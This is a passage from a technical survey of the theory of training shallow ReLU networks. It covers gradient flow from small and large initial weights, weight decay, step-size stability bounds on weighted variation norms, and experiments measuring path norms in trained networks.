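With the square loss, gradient flow can stop at finite weights, so the starting point continues to matter and the analysis has to follow the whole path. Most progress has come from studying small initial weights. Near zero, each neuron's weights change direction much faster than they move away from zero. A neuron with a positive output weight climbs the function G on the unit sphere, and one with a negative output weight descends it. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this early alignment in 2018. If G has few critical points, the neurons soon point in only a few distinct directions, however wide the network is. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview that links the subject to deep learning, reports that G often seems to have few critical points. It also reports that the early-alignment approximation holds only while the outputs are small, and that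 extending it to more than two layers seems to be wide open.

In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) prove that gradient flow fits the data exactly when the inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the initial weights are random with |v| = ‖w‖ for each neuron and a small overall scale α. They also prove that, as α tends to zero, the end point of the flow tends to an interpolant with the smallest ½‖θ‖², whose function therefore has the smallest variation norm among interpolants.

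For example, take three such inputs with labels 3, 4 and −1, and α = 10⁻⁶. The neurons with positive output weights that are active at both positive points first align with 3x₁ + 4x₂. Their length then grows like e^{Dt}, where D = √(3² + 4²)/3 = 5/3 is the strength of the pull, so they reach normal size at about t = 13.8/D ≈ 8. They fit the labels 3 and 4 almost at once and stop growing. The third point's pull has strength 1/3, so its neurons reach normal size at about t = 41. Between these times the loss stays near 1/6, and the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Training therefore alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

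The final network is equivalent to two neurons and has path norm 5 + 1 = 6, the smallest possible for a network that fits these data. The neurons with positive output weights must together contribute at least 3 and 4 at the first two points, so their contributions at these points add up to a vector of length at least 5. Each neuron's contribution has length at most |v|‖w‖, so by the triangle inequality these neurons have total path norm at least 5. The same argument for the negative label shows that the neurons with negative output weights have total path norm at least 1. A linear function also fits these data, but writing it as a pair of opposite neurons gives path norm 2√26 ≈ 10.2. The flow therefore ends at a nonlinear function even though a linear one fits, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

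The proof requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight that starts out active at every positive point, and one with a negative output weight that starts out active at every negative point. With 30 positive labels, a random neuron meets the first condition with probability 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion, so the width must be exponential in the number of data points. These neurons are also necessary for reaching the smallest norm. The bound on α also shrinks exponentially with the number of points.

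Orthogonality limits the data to at most as many points as there are input dimensions, which means only two points for one input plus a bias. For general data, neurons change direction while they grow, and training no longer separates into phases.

### Networks of moderate width

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, keep the orthogonal inputs but allow any width from a multiple of log n to a bound exponential in n, where n is the number of data points. As the initial scale tends to zero, the flow jumps from one saddle to the next. At each jump, one neuron grows from zero to its final size and fits all the points of its own sign that activate it and that no earlier neuron has fitted. They give an algorithm that computes the order and times of the jumps from the initial weights and the data, without training the network.

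Suppose the labels are 3, 2 and 1, and the network has two neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A is active at the first two points and neuron B at the last two. Neuron A has the stronger pull, √13 against √5 in the same units, so it grows first and fits the labels 3 and 2. Neuron B then fits the remaining label, 1. The resulting path norm is √13 + 1 ≈ 4.61. A single neuron active at all three points would fit the same labels with a path norm of √14 ≈ 3.74.

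In general, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining points of its sign. With n positive labels equal to 1, the neurons would therefore have norms of about √(n/2), √(n/4), √(n/8) and so on, which add up to about 2.4√n. The smallest possible value is √n, and one neuron for each point would give n. Town and colleagues prove with high probability that

½‖θ‖² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) max|y_i|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. If the labels are all of similar size, the norm is within a constant factor of the smallest. They cite a 2025 proof that, with high probability, networks of width below about 2ⁿ do not reach the smallest norm itself. Their bound does not depend on the width, so it leaves open how quickly the norm falls as the network gets wider.

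A norm within a constant factor of the minimum is enough for the generalisation bounds of the previous section, which are proportional to the norm, but not for the theorems about the shape of minimisers, such as where they have kinks, because those hold only for exact minimisers.

### Large initial weights and the lazy regime

If the network is very wide and its initial weights are not small, each weight needs to move only a little to fit the data. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point, as in a kernel method. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) works out which data-fitting function gradient descent finds in this case.

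For one input, the mechanism takes a few lines. In a linear model, gradient descent on the square loss converges to the solution closest to the starting point. Suppose for simplicity that all input weights are ±1, and that the kinks of the N neurons have density ρ(x). If the output weights of the neurons with kinks near x change by δ(x), then f″(x) changes by Nρ(x)δ(x). The total squared change of the weights is

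N∫ρδ² = (1/N) ∫ (f″ − f₀″)²/ρ,

where f₀ is the initial function. Training therefore selects the interpolant that minimises an L2 penalty on the change in curvature, with a weight that is large where few neurons have their kinks.

Jin and Montúfar prove that, for a wide enough network and after subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels, the trained function is within a distance of order 1/√N of this minimiser with high probability. If the parameters start from uniform distributions that cover the data, the weight is constant. If f₀ is also zero, the result is a cubic spline, as Williams and colleagues had found. In the earlier example, this spline is the arch through the three points. If the input weights and biases start as standard Gaussians, the weight is proportional to (1 + x²)², so curvature at x = 3 counts 100 times as much as curvature at the origin. Stopping training at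 time t has roughly the same effect as fitting a smoothing spline with a penalty proportional to 1/t.

With several inputs, the penalty uses the same combination of Radon transform and derivatives as the variation norm, but takes its weighted square instead of its absolute value. If the directions and biases are uniformly distributed, the minimiser is f₀ plus an affine function plus one term λ_j‖x − x_j‖³ for each data point x_j.

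How long a network stays lazy depends on the loss. With the square loss, the flow stops once the network fits the data, and the weights can stay near their starting values. With the logistic loss, the weights must grow without limit, so they eventually leave any neighbourhood of the starting point. Chizat and Bach give an example where a network with large initial weights first approaches the largest-margin classifier for a kernel and later the largest-margin classifier for the variation norm.

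### A single neuron that minimises no fixed function

In each result so far, training minimises a specific function of the weights, at least approximately and under that result's assumptions. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves that no such function exists in general, even for a single neuron [w·x]_+ trained from w = 0.

The data are the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) with labels 16, 18 and 0, where γ ≥ 0 is a parameter. Every vector w = (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits these data exactly for every γ. The shortest such vector has s = 0. Gradient flow ends at this vector when γ = 0, but at s ≈ −0.04 when γ = 1 and s ≈ −0.21 when γ = 5.

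This happens because the neuron is active at the third point for only part of the path. At the start, the first two points pull w in the direction (120, 20, 0), so w₂ rises, although it must end at −1. The output at the third point, γ(w₂ + w₃), is then positive while the label is 0, so the flow pushes w₂ and w₃ down. Later w₂ + w₃ falls below zero and the neuron becomes inactive at the third point. The other two points have third coordinate zero, so w₃ no longer changes and stays negative. For a ReLU, the label 0 requires only that w·x_i ≤ 0. A strictly increasing activation avoids this problem because each label then fixes w·x_i exactly. Vardi and Shamir show that in that case the flow, if it fits the data, ends at the solution closest to its starting point.

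Suppose that the flow always ended at a minimiser of some function R(w) among the weights that fit the data. The end points for γ = 0 and γ = 1 both lie on the half-line of vectors (5, −1, s) and must both minimise R there, so R has the same value at each. Rotating and rescaling the data shows that R(w) = R(w + v) for every nonzero w and every v that is perpendicular to w and about 0.8 percent as long. Chains of such steps connect vectors of every direction and reach arbitrarily long ones. Since R is also never smaller further out along these half-lines, it must be constant except possibly at w = 0, so minimising it does not determine which weights the flow reaches.

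For a neuron v[w·x]_+ with a trainable output weight, Vardi and Shamir reach the same conclusion, except that the function R can express the balance |v| = ‖w‖. Their proof assumes that a certain limit of the flow exists and is negative, and they support this assumption with numerical evidence. The variation norm of this neuron is |v|‖w‖, so minimizing this norm cannot be the exact rule for every network and every data set. A rule that depends on the data, or that holds only for wide networks, remains possible.

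The counterexample excludes an exact rule, but the gap it shows is small. For γ = 5, the flow ends at a vector of length 5.103, while the shortest solution has length 5.099. More generally, if the flow from zero converges and fits the data, its end point is at most twice as long as the shortest solution, w*. If w·x_i is larger than w*·x_i at a data point x_i, the neuron's output is at least the label, so that point's contribution to the flow can only push w·x_i down. If w·x_i is smaller, the contribution can only push it up. The distance from w to w* therefore never increases. It starts at ‖w*‖, so the end point has length at most 2‖w*‖.

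*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) looks for approximate rules of this kind in high-dimensional regression, including for the model [w₊·x]_+ − [w₋·x]_+. Finding the solution with the smallest ‖w₊‖² + ‖w₋‖² is not a convex problem, but that solution also solves a convex problem in which the set of data points activating each neuron is fixed. The paper uses this to compare gradient descent with the minimum-norm solution. Because the output weights are fixed at 1 and −1, the norm here is an ℓ2 norm, not the variation norm.

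### Small weight decay after the fit

Weight decay can alter the solution long after the network fits the data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyse gradient flow on a loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² as λ tends to zero. On any fixed time interval, the path approaches that of the unpenalised flow. At times of order 1/λ, the weights then drift along the set of solutions in the direction that reduces ‖θ‖² fastest. They offer this as an explanation of grokking, in which a network's test error falls long after its training error has reached zero.

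A single neuron v[wx]_+ trained on one data point, x = 1, y = 1, shows the two time scales. Without a penalty, the weights v = ¼ and w = 4 fit the point and do not change. With weight decay, the difference w² − v², which the unpenalised flow conserves, decays like e^{−2λt}. For λ = 0.001 it halves every 350 units of time, and the weights move along the curve vw = 1 until both are close to 1, which reduces v² + w² from about 16 to 2.

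The theorem guarantees only that the limit points as λ tends to zero are stationary points of ‖θ‖² on the set of solutions, not necessarily minima. The proof assumes that this set is a smooth surface of local minima and that the unpenalised flow stays bounded. These assumptions exclude separable classification problems with the logistic loss, and the proof's smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks. In the example with two perpendicular points, a ReLU network can fail to reach the minimum norm. Weight decay shrinks the negative input of the first neuron at x₂ towards zero but never makes it positive, so the neurons still fit one point each, with a norm close to 2 instead of the minimum √2.

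Whether training with weight decay can reach the global minimum also depends on the network's width. The representer theorem shows that n neurons are enough for a solution to exist. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier and Bowditch, 2025) shows that at a much larger width, of order min(n^d, 2ⁿ), bad local minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima, and uses orthogonal data to show that so large a width can be necessary. For n = 100 data points in d = 10 dimensions, this is of order 10²⁰ neurons. The result mainly concerns large initial weights, because gradient flow from small ones can still converge to bad local minima.

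## What is proved about gradient training with larger steps

Gradient descent with a fixed step size can settle only at minima where the curvature of the loss is low enough for that step size, whereas gradient flow can settle at any minimum, however sharp. For shallow ReLU networks, this limit on curvature implies a limit on a weighted form of the variation norm, whatever the initial weights.

### Why large steps rule out sharp minima

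The loss ½hθ² has curvature h and its minimum at θ = 0. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces θ by θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if |1 − ηh| < 1, which means h < 2/η. For η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. With h = 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so θ alternates in sign as it approaches zero. With h = 21, the factor is −1.1, and a distance of 0.001 grows to 0.117 in 50 steps.

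Near a minimum, a general smooth loss is approximately quadratic, and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of h. Along each eigenvector, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. A minimum is linearly stable if gradient descent on the quadratic approximation stays close to it after starting close to it, which requires the largest eigenvalue to be at most 2/η. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that linear stability under stochastic gradient descent requires the same bound, because the average stochastic step is a gradient descent step.

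The condition often holds even in runs that never settle. In 2020 Jeremy Cohen and co-authors reported that the largest eigenvalue typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime they named the edge of stability.

### From the curvature of the loss to the kinks of the function

Mulayoff and colleagues study networks with one input, an unpenalised constant in the output and the loss (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)². If the network fits all n points exactly, the Hessian of the loss is the average over the data of ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ, where ∇f(x_i) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average of these vectors.

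This length can be computed neuron by neuron. The output constant has derivative 1 and contributes 1. For a neuron v[wx − b]_+ with its kink at t, let p be the fraction of data points at which it is active, m the average distance of those points from t, and a their average position. The average derivative is p|w|m with respect to v, vpa with respect to w, and −vp with respect to b. The squares of these three numbers add up to

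p²w²m² + v²p²(1 + a²) ≥ 2|v||w| · p²m√(1 + a²),

by the inequality that turned weight decay into the path norm. Rescaling a neuron can make the loss flatter, but only down to a floor proportional to |v||w|. Let g(t) be the smaller of the two values that p²m√(1 + a²) takes for a right-facing and a left-facing neuron with a kink at t. Adding up the neurons gives

1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ largest eigenvalue ≤ 2/η,

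and therefore

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

For η = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is at most 20 and the weighted norm is at most 9.5. The bound on the weighted norm does not depend on the number of neurons. At η = 2 this bound is zero, so the function must be a straight line between the first and last data points.

The weight g is largest near the middle of the data, falls towards the edges and is zero beyond them. For many data points spread evenly over [−1, 1], the bound allows a function with a single kink the following changes of slope:

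| Position of the kink | Weight g | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 | Largest slope change, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 68 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0195 | 486 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 | 2,900 |
| Beyond 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Every stable solution satisfies the bound, but the bound does not imply that gradient descent converges or that it finds the solution with the smallest weighted norm. Mulayoff and colleagues observed the expected effect of the step size when they tripled it near a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother interpolant.

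The theorem also assumes that no kink lies exactly at a data point, where the loss has no second derivative. Interpolants with few kinks often have kinks at data points. A second theorem covers this case but adds an error term, which is small only if the weights are bounded and the number of neurons exceeds the number of kinks in the function by much less than n. The second theorem therefore gives little information about very wide networks.

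### Noisy labels with one input

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, remove the assumption that the network fits the data exactly. The Hessian then has a second part, the average of the errors f(x_i) − y_i times the second derivatives of the output. Each neuron has its own block in this matrix, so extra neurons do not raise its largest eigenvalue. For inputs between −x_max and x_max, with x_max ≥ 1, the bound becomes

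∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max√(2L),

where L is the training loss. It holds at every point with curvature at most 2/η where the loss is twice differentiable, whether or not that point is a minimum.

They use this to show that, for any fixed step size η, enough noisy data make every interpolating network unstable, however wide it is. Suppose the n inputs are evenly spaced on [−1, 1], the true function is zero and the labels are noise with standard deviation σ. Any function that fits the labels exactly has a weighted norm of order σn². With σ = 0.1, this norm is about 35 for 100 points and about 3,550 for 1,000 points, so a stable interpolant is possible only for η below about 0.028 and 0.00028, respectively.

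Away from the edges, a bound on the weighted norm implies a bound on the ordinary norm. If the data are uniform on [−1, 1], g is at least 0.006 on the middle two-thirds of the interval, so a weighted norm of 9.5 implies that ∫|f″| is at most about 1,600 there. Qiao and colleagues prove that, for stable networks with bounded outputs, the gap between training and test error on such an interval tends to zero at the rate n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors.

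Qiao and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithms, which is the optimal rate and one that kernel methods cannot reach. The theorem assumes that the target's norm is not too large for the step size, that the weights are bounded, and that the network fits the labels on the interval at least as well as the target does. The last condition held in their simulations, but they did not prove that gradient descent meets it. The step size η acts like the parameter λ in weight decay. A larger η makes the bound tighter, but if η is too large, no stable function is close to the target.

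The guarantee is weaker near the edges. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove a rate of n^(−4/11) over the whole interval and show that no method can do better than n^(−1/2) over all targets of bounded weighted norm.

### Several inputs

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the bound for interpolating solutions to several inputs. If no two neurons share a hyperplane, it reads

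Σ|v_k|‖w_k‖ g_k ≤ 1/η − ½,

where g_k is again the smaller value of p²m√(1 + ‖a‖²) for the neuron and its mirror image. The distance m is now measured from the hyperplane, and a is the average position vector. With all g_k equal to 1, the left side is the Radon seminorm.

The pyramid from the earlier section has infinite weighted norm if it lies inside the region spanned by the data. In that case, no sequence of shallow networks that are stable at a fixed step size can approach it, however wide they are. Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent can converge to the network with two hidden layers that computes the pyramid.

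A partial converse also holds. If a function fits the data, has a small Radon seminorm and is nearly flat somewhere, then some choice of weights computes it at a minimum with low curvature, which is therefore stable for a reasonably large step size. In high dimensions, however, a function computed at a flat minimum need not have a small Radon seminorm.

### Neurons that are active on few points

Liang, Qiao and colleagues study inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball in d dimensions. A neuron whose hyperplane lies at distance 1 − ε from the centre is active only on a thin cap. The cap contains a fraction of order ε^((d+1)/2) of the data, and its points lie at a distance of order ε from the hyperplane. The weight g is therefore of order ε^(d+2). In ten dimensions, a neuron at distance 0.9 is active on about one point in 72,000, compared with one in 20 in one dimension.

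The neuron needs a path norm of 1/ε to reach height 1 at the top of its cap, but its weighted norm is only of order ε^(d+1). About ε^(−(d−1)/2) such caps fit around the ball without overlapping. A network with one neuron on each cap has a path norm of order ε^(−(d+1)/2), which grows without limit as ε shrinks, and a weighted norm of order ε^((d+3)/2), which tends to zero. The stability bound therefore allows any combination of signs on the caps.

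These functions are hard to learn. If ε is about n^(−2/(d+1)), each cap contains about one data point, and one noisy label is not enough to determine the sign reliably. The caps together cover a fraction of about ε of the ball, so the mean squared error is also of order n^(−2/(d+1)). Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate over all targets of bounded weighted norm. They also prove an upper bound for stable networks that fit each label at least as closely as the target does. The table gives the exponent r in the error rate n^(−r), leaving out logarithms.

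| Inputs d | Bounded Radon seminorm, weight decay | Bounded weighted norm, limit for any method | Bounded weighted norm, proved for stable networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

With ten inputs, the limit for the weighted norm implies that reducing the error tenfold takes at least about 316,000 times as much data. The earlier figure for weight decay was 59 times. Liang, Qiao and colleagues describe this as an exponential separation between flat and low-norm solutions. However, the table compares different sets of targets, and weight decay could not learn the hard targets any faster. Liang, Qiao and colleagues also prove a similar lower bound for the gap between training and test error, so some stable networks can have low training error and much higher test error. Neither result proves that gradient descent reaches such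 a network when the target is simple.

Their experiments suggest that it can. They trained 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten variables, with noise variance 1. With step size η = 0.9 and no weight decay, most neurons were active on at most 10 percent of the data but kept large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering. The mean squared distance from the true function at the training inputs was 1.105, so the network had largely reproduced the noise. With weight decay it was 0.055, but that run also used a much smaller step size, 0.01, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

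### Data that are harder to isolate

On a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any data point from all the others, whereas with one input a neuron can separate only the first or last. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) uses this to fit arbitrary labels on the unit sphere at a flat minimum. Each data point gets its own neuron, with output weight 1 or −1 and input weights scaled so that the neuron produces the label. Only one data point affects each neuron, so the neuron contributes at most (D² + 2)/n to the curvature if the labels are at most D in absolute value. The output constant raises the total to at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 points with labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003, so the network is stable for any step size up to about 1.99, even if the labels are pure noise.

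In cases between the sphere and the one-dimensional interval, the result depends on how much of the data lies near the boundary. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues consider distributions that look the same in every direction and put a fraction of about ε^α of the data within ε of the unit sphere. The gap between training and test error can shrink no faster than n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)) over functions of bounded weighted norm. With ten inputs (d = 10), this rate is n^(−0.02) for α = 0.1 and n^(−0.53) for α = 5.

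The guarantees are better if the data have low-dimensional structure. Suppose the data lie on J balls, each in its own m-dimensional plane in d-dimensional space. On one of these planes, only the part of a neuron's weight vector parallel to the plane affects its output, so the other directions do not help it isolate points. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that, for all stable networks, the gap is at most a bound that falls like n^(−1/(2m+4)), a rate that does not depend on d.

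The exponent is better than for data distributed uniformly in the ball, but the bound is still loose. For data on lines, the rate is n^(−1/6), and the bound also contains a factor J^(4/m), which is 160,000 for 20 lines, and a constant that may depend on d. The experiment is more informative than the bound. In 50 dimensions with noise variance 1, gradient descent ended at a mean squared distance from the true function, measured at the training inputs, of 1.02 for points from a sphere and 0.07 for points from 20 lines.

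*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) considers inputs whose coordinates are 1 or −1, which also lie on a sphere, with the product of the first two coordinates as the label. A neuron with input weights rx_i and bias r(d − 1) is active at the corner x_i and at no other corner, so a network with one such neuron for each training point can memorise the labels. This network can be as flat, measured by the Hessian trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), as one that generalises, but the generalising network has smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

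### Minimal curvature and other losses

A step size only sets an upper limit on the curvature. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study the flattest interpolants, those whose Hessian trace is within a constant factor of the minimum. They assume Gaussian inputs, as many data points as dimensions, and targets that depend on a few directions. When the target is a sum of functions of one direction each, they report that every such interpolant has a small test error if the label noise is low and the network can approximate the target well.

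For a ReLU neuron without a bias that is active on half the data, the smallest trace after rescaling is about √d|v|‖w‖. Among networks of such neurons, the flattest therefore have the smallest path norm. The argument seems to need neurons that are active on many points. When n = d, the Gaussian inputs are linearly independent, so a neuron can be active at only one data point and add as little as 2√d|y_i|/n to the trace. A network with one such neuron for each data point has a trace of 2√d times the average |y_i|, the same order as for a network that computes a simple target.

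The link between flatness and smoothness also depends on the loss. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) shows that it fails for classification with the logistic loss, even with one-dimensional inputs. The logistic loss is nearly flat where a prediction is confident, so if a network gives each of the n training points a score of size γ with the correct sign, the curvature is of order at most (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which tends to zero as γ grows, whatever the labels are. For networks that already predict reasonably well, the paper proves a near-optimal rate, but only between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the predictions are uncertain.

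### Comparison with gradient flow and weight decay

The stability results need much weaker assumptions than the gradient flow results, but they also prove less. They do not require orthogonal inputs, tiny initial weights or infinite width, and they allow noisy labels. In special cases, gradient flow provably reaches an interpolant of smallest variation norm, while stability gives only an upper bound on a weighted norm. This bound loosens as the step size shrinks. It is 999.5 for η = 0.001, and in the limit of gradient flow there is no bound. Mulayoff and colleagues note that such a bound is compatible with Vardi and Shamir's proof that no fixed function of the weights describes the outcome exactly.

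The two approaches also work best with different losses. The theorem of Chizat and Bach relies on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Because of that tail, the loss can be flat around confident networks, so a large step size does not give the protection it gives with the square loss.

Weight decay controls every kink equally, including those near the edge of the data, and when the penalised loss is small enough, its guarantee does not worsen with dimension in the same way. It also helps with the logistic loss, for which Qiao and Wang bound the gap between training and test error for stable networks with bounded weights. The advantage of the stability results over the optimal rates for weight decay is that they apply wherever gradient descent settles, without assuming a global minimum.

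*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies training with weight decay and random noise. It proves that, in the limit of infinite width and small steps, the distribution of neurons converges to a unique limit for suitably smoothed ReLUs. As the noise then tends to zero, the network's input weights and biases collapse onto finitely many directions for any data. There are fewer than twice as many directions as activation patterns, but this bound can be very large when there are more than a few inputs.

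## Experiments and measurements on trained networks

The theorems do not establish whether ordinary training finds functions of small norm, or whether such functions predict better than others that fit the same data. Testing either claim requires a value for the norm of a trained network, which is hard to obtain when the network has more than one input variable.

### What the weights reveal about the norm

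With one input, the formula of Savarese and colleagues gives the norm exactly. With several inputs, experimenters usually compute the path norm Σ|v_k|‖w_k‖ from the trained weights. This is only an upper bound on the variation norm, because another set of neurons may compute the same function with a smaller path norm. Looking for such a set requires searching over all possible neurons, the same search that makes each step of the conditional gradient method NP-hard. Proving that no such set exists is no easier, because the duality argument requires checking a condition at every possible neuron.

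A small path norm therefore guarantees a small variation norm, but the variation norm can be small even when the path norm is large. Even the exact variation norm can overstate how complex a fit is. For example, the network 100[x]_+ − 100[x − 0.001]_+ is zero for negative x, rises to 0.1 over a distance of 0.001 and then stays flat. Its path norm and its variation norm on the real line are both 200. At the data points −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 its values are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Joining these points with straight lines fits the data equally well and gives a function of norm 0.2. The network's norm is 1,000 times larger because its two neurons almost cancel, and wide networks with random starting weights contain many such neurons.

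### Reaching the smallest norm with weight decay

Savarese and colleagues fitted ten data points with one-dimensional inputs, where the smallest norm of any function that fits them is 4.35. They trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons, both more than the representer theorem requires for ten points, on the squared error with weight decay λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks fitted the points with a weight decay penalty of 4.35, although the training problem is not convex. Their weights were therefore balanced, and no neurons were wasted.

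The two networks nevertheless computed visibly different functions. In one region, the slope changed gradually in one network and abruptly in the other, a difference that does not affect ∫|f″|. The experiment confirms the value that the theory predicts and its prediction that different functions can attain that value. It used a single data set with one input variable, and it does not bear on training without a penalty.

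On larger problems, training may take very long to get this far. In *PathProx*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that stochastic gradient descent is an inefficient way to minimise the weight decay objective. Each step of weight decay multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below 1, which shrinks a useless neuron but never removes it. Their algorithm penalises Σ‖v_k‖‖w_k‖ instead. It keeps the input weights of each neuron at length 1, takes a gradient step on the loss, and then shortens the vector of output weights by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that.

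Suppose a neuron with path norm 0.001 no longer affects the loss, and the step size times λ is 0.0001. Under ordinary weight decay, the neuron's path norm halves about every 3,500 steps. PathProx subtracts 0.0001 from the path norm at each step, so it removes the neuron after ten steps.

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, PathProx and standard training with weight decay both fitted the training data perfectly. PathProx lowered the weight decay objective faster, reached sparser solutions and produced functions with smaller slopes at unseen inputs. On a two-class problem, both methods eventually reached the same function, but PathProx did so much sooner. The two penalties have the same minimisers up to rescaling, so the differences come from the algorithm, not the norm. A network trained with weight decay for a fixed number of steps can therefore be some way from the minimiser that the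 theorems describe, especially in its number of active neurons.

### Training one layer or both

Theory predicts that training both layers will beat training only the output weights when the classes differ along a few directions. Chizat and Bach constructed data to test this. The first two coordinates of each input lie in one of nine discs of radius 1/8 in a three-by-three grid, and each disc has a random class. The other coordinates are uniform noise between −½ and ½. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on the logistic loss, either adjusting all the weights or leaving the random hidden weights fixed.

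In two dimensions, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. This matches the difference between the variation norm and an RKHS norm. The higher-dimensional experiments varied the sample size with 15 input variables, and the number of input variables with 256 data points. Training both layers gave lower test error, averaged over 20 runs. The results agreed with the theory even though the experiments did not meet its assumptions, since the networks had finite width, the training steps were of finite size and the ReLU is not differentiable.

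Chizat and Bach's guarantee for the variation norm does not explain the size of the test error. Its main term is roughly (R/Δ)^(5/2)/√n, where R is the largest length of an input vector, Δ is the distance between the classes in the best two-dimensional projection, and n is the number of training points. For 15 variables and 256 points, R is about 1.9 and Δ is 1/8, so the term is above 50 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while an error probability is at most 1.

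The design also limits what one can infer about the norm. The data favor any method that can find the two relevant coordinates, which a network with frozen hidden weights cannot do. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learning the hidden weights helps on such data. Attributing the advantage to the norm itself would require comparing trained networks with different variation norms.

### Width beyond a perfect fit

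In the 2014 experiments described at the start, the test error of shallow networks kept falling as width increased beyond the point of zero training error. Neyshabur and colleagues changed the labels to rule out the possibility that this happened because wider networks can represent the target more accurately. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden neurons for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on all the images and then replaced every label with that network's prediction. A network of this size can represent the new target exactly, so extra neurons cannot improve the representation. With 2,000 training images and five repetitions, the test error still fell as the width grew.

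They also tried weight decay, choosing λ on separate validation images. This lowered the test error slightly, and wider networks still did better. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with a conjugate gradient method that uses all the data at each step gave almost identical results, so the randomness of small batches does not seem to be the cause.

The errors that Neyshabur and colleagues measured are consistent with an explanation based on norms. Every narrow network is also a wide one with some weights set to zero, so the smallest norm that fits the data cannot rise as width increases. However, Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure norms. Later researchers measured the weights directly, and their first attempts gave numbers that were far too large.

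### Bounds that exceed any possible error

A generalisation bound is vacuous if it is larger than the largest possible error. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) tested path-norm bounds on a network of practical size. The path norm of a deep network is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. They extended the norm to networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, and showed that one pass through a modified copy of the network computes it.

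For ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the bound exceeded the observed generalisation error by roughly 30 orders of magnitude. Bounds of this kind shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so closing the gap with data alone would take about 10⁶⁰ times as many images. Setting many weights to zero with standard methods lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude, but it was still far too large.

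Depth is a likely source of the excess. Fully connected ReLU networks are often initialized with random weights whose variance keeps the outputs at about the same size from layer to layer. With 512 neurons per layer, this variance is 2/512, and each layer multiplies the path norm by about 25. Ten layers therefore multiply it by about 10¹⁴, although the outputs do not grow, because the path norm adds absolute values and ignores the cancellation between paths.

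The product of the layers' weight-matrix norms is an even worse measure than the path norm. It is never smaller than the corresponding path norm, and it can be arbitrarily large when the path norm is zero. For example, suppose one neuron has input weight 1,000 and output weight 0, and another has input weight 0 and output weight 1,000. The network computes the zero function and has path norm 0, but the product of the layers' norms is a million.

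### Measuring from the starting weights

Shallow networks avoid the growth with depth, but random starting weights make their path norm grow with width. Suppose each of m neurons starts with input weights of length 1 and an output weight of 1/√m or −1/√m. The path norm is then √m before training. For inputs of length 1, the standard bound on the gap between training and test loss is 4(path norm + 1)/√n plus a small term. With n = 13,007 data points and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound gives the following values for an untrained network.

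| Width m | Path norm of the starting weights | Main term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 4.5 |
| 262,144 | 512 | 18 |

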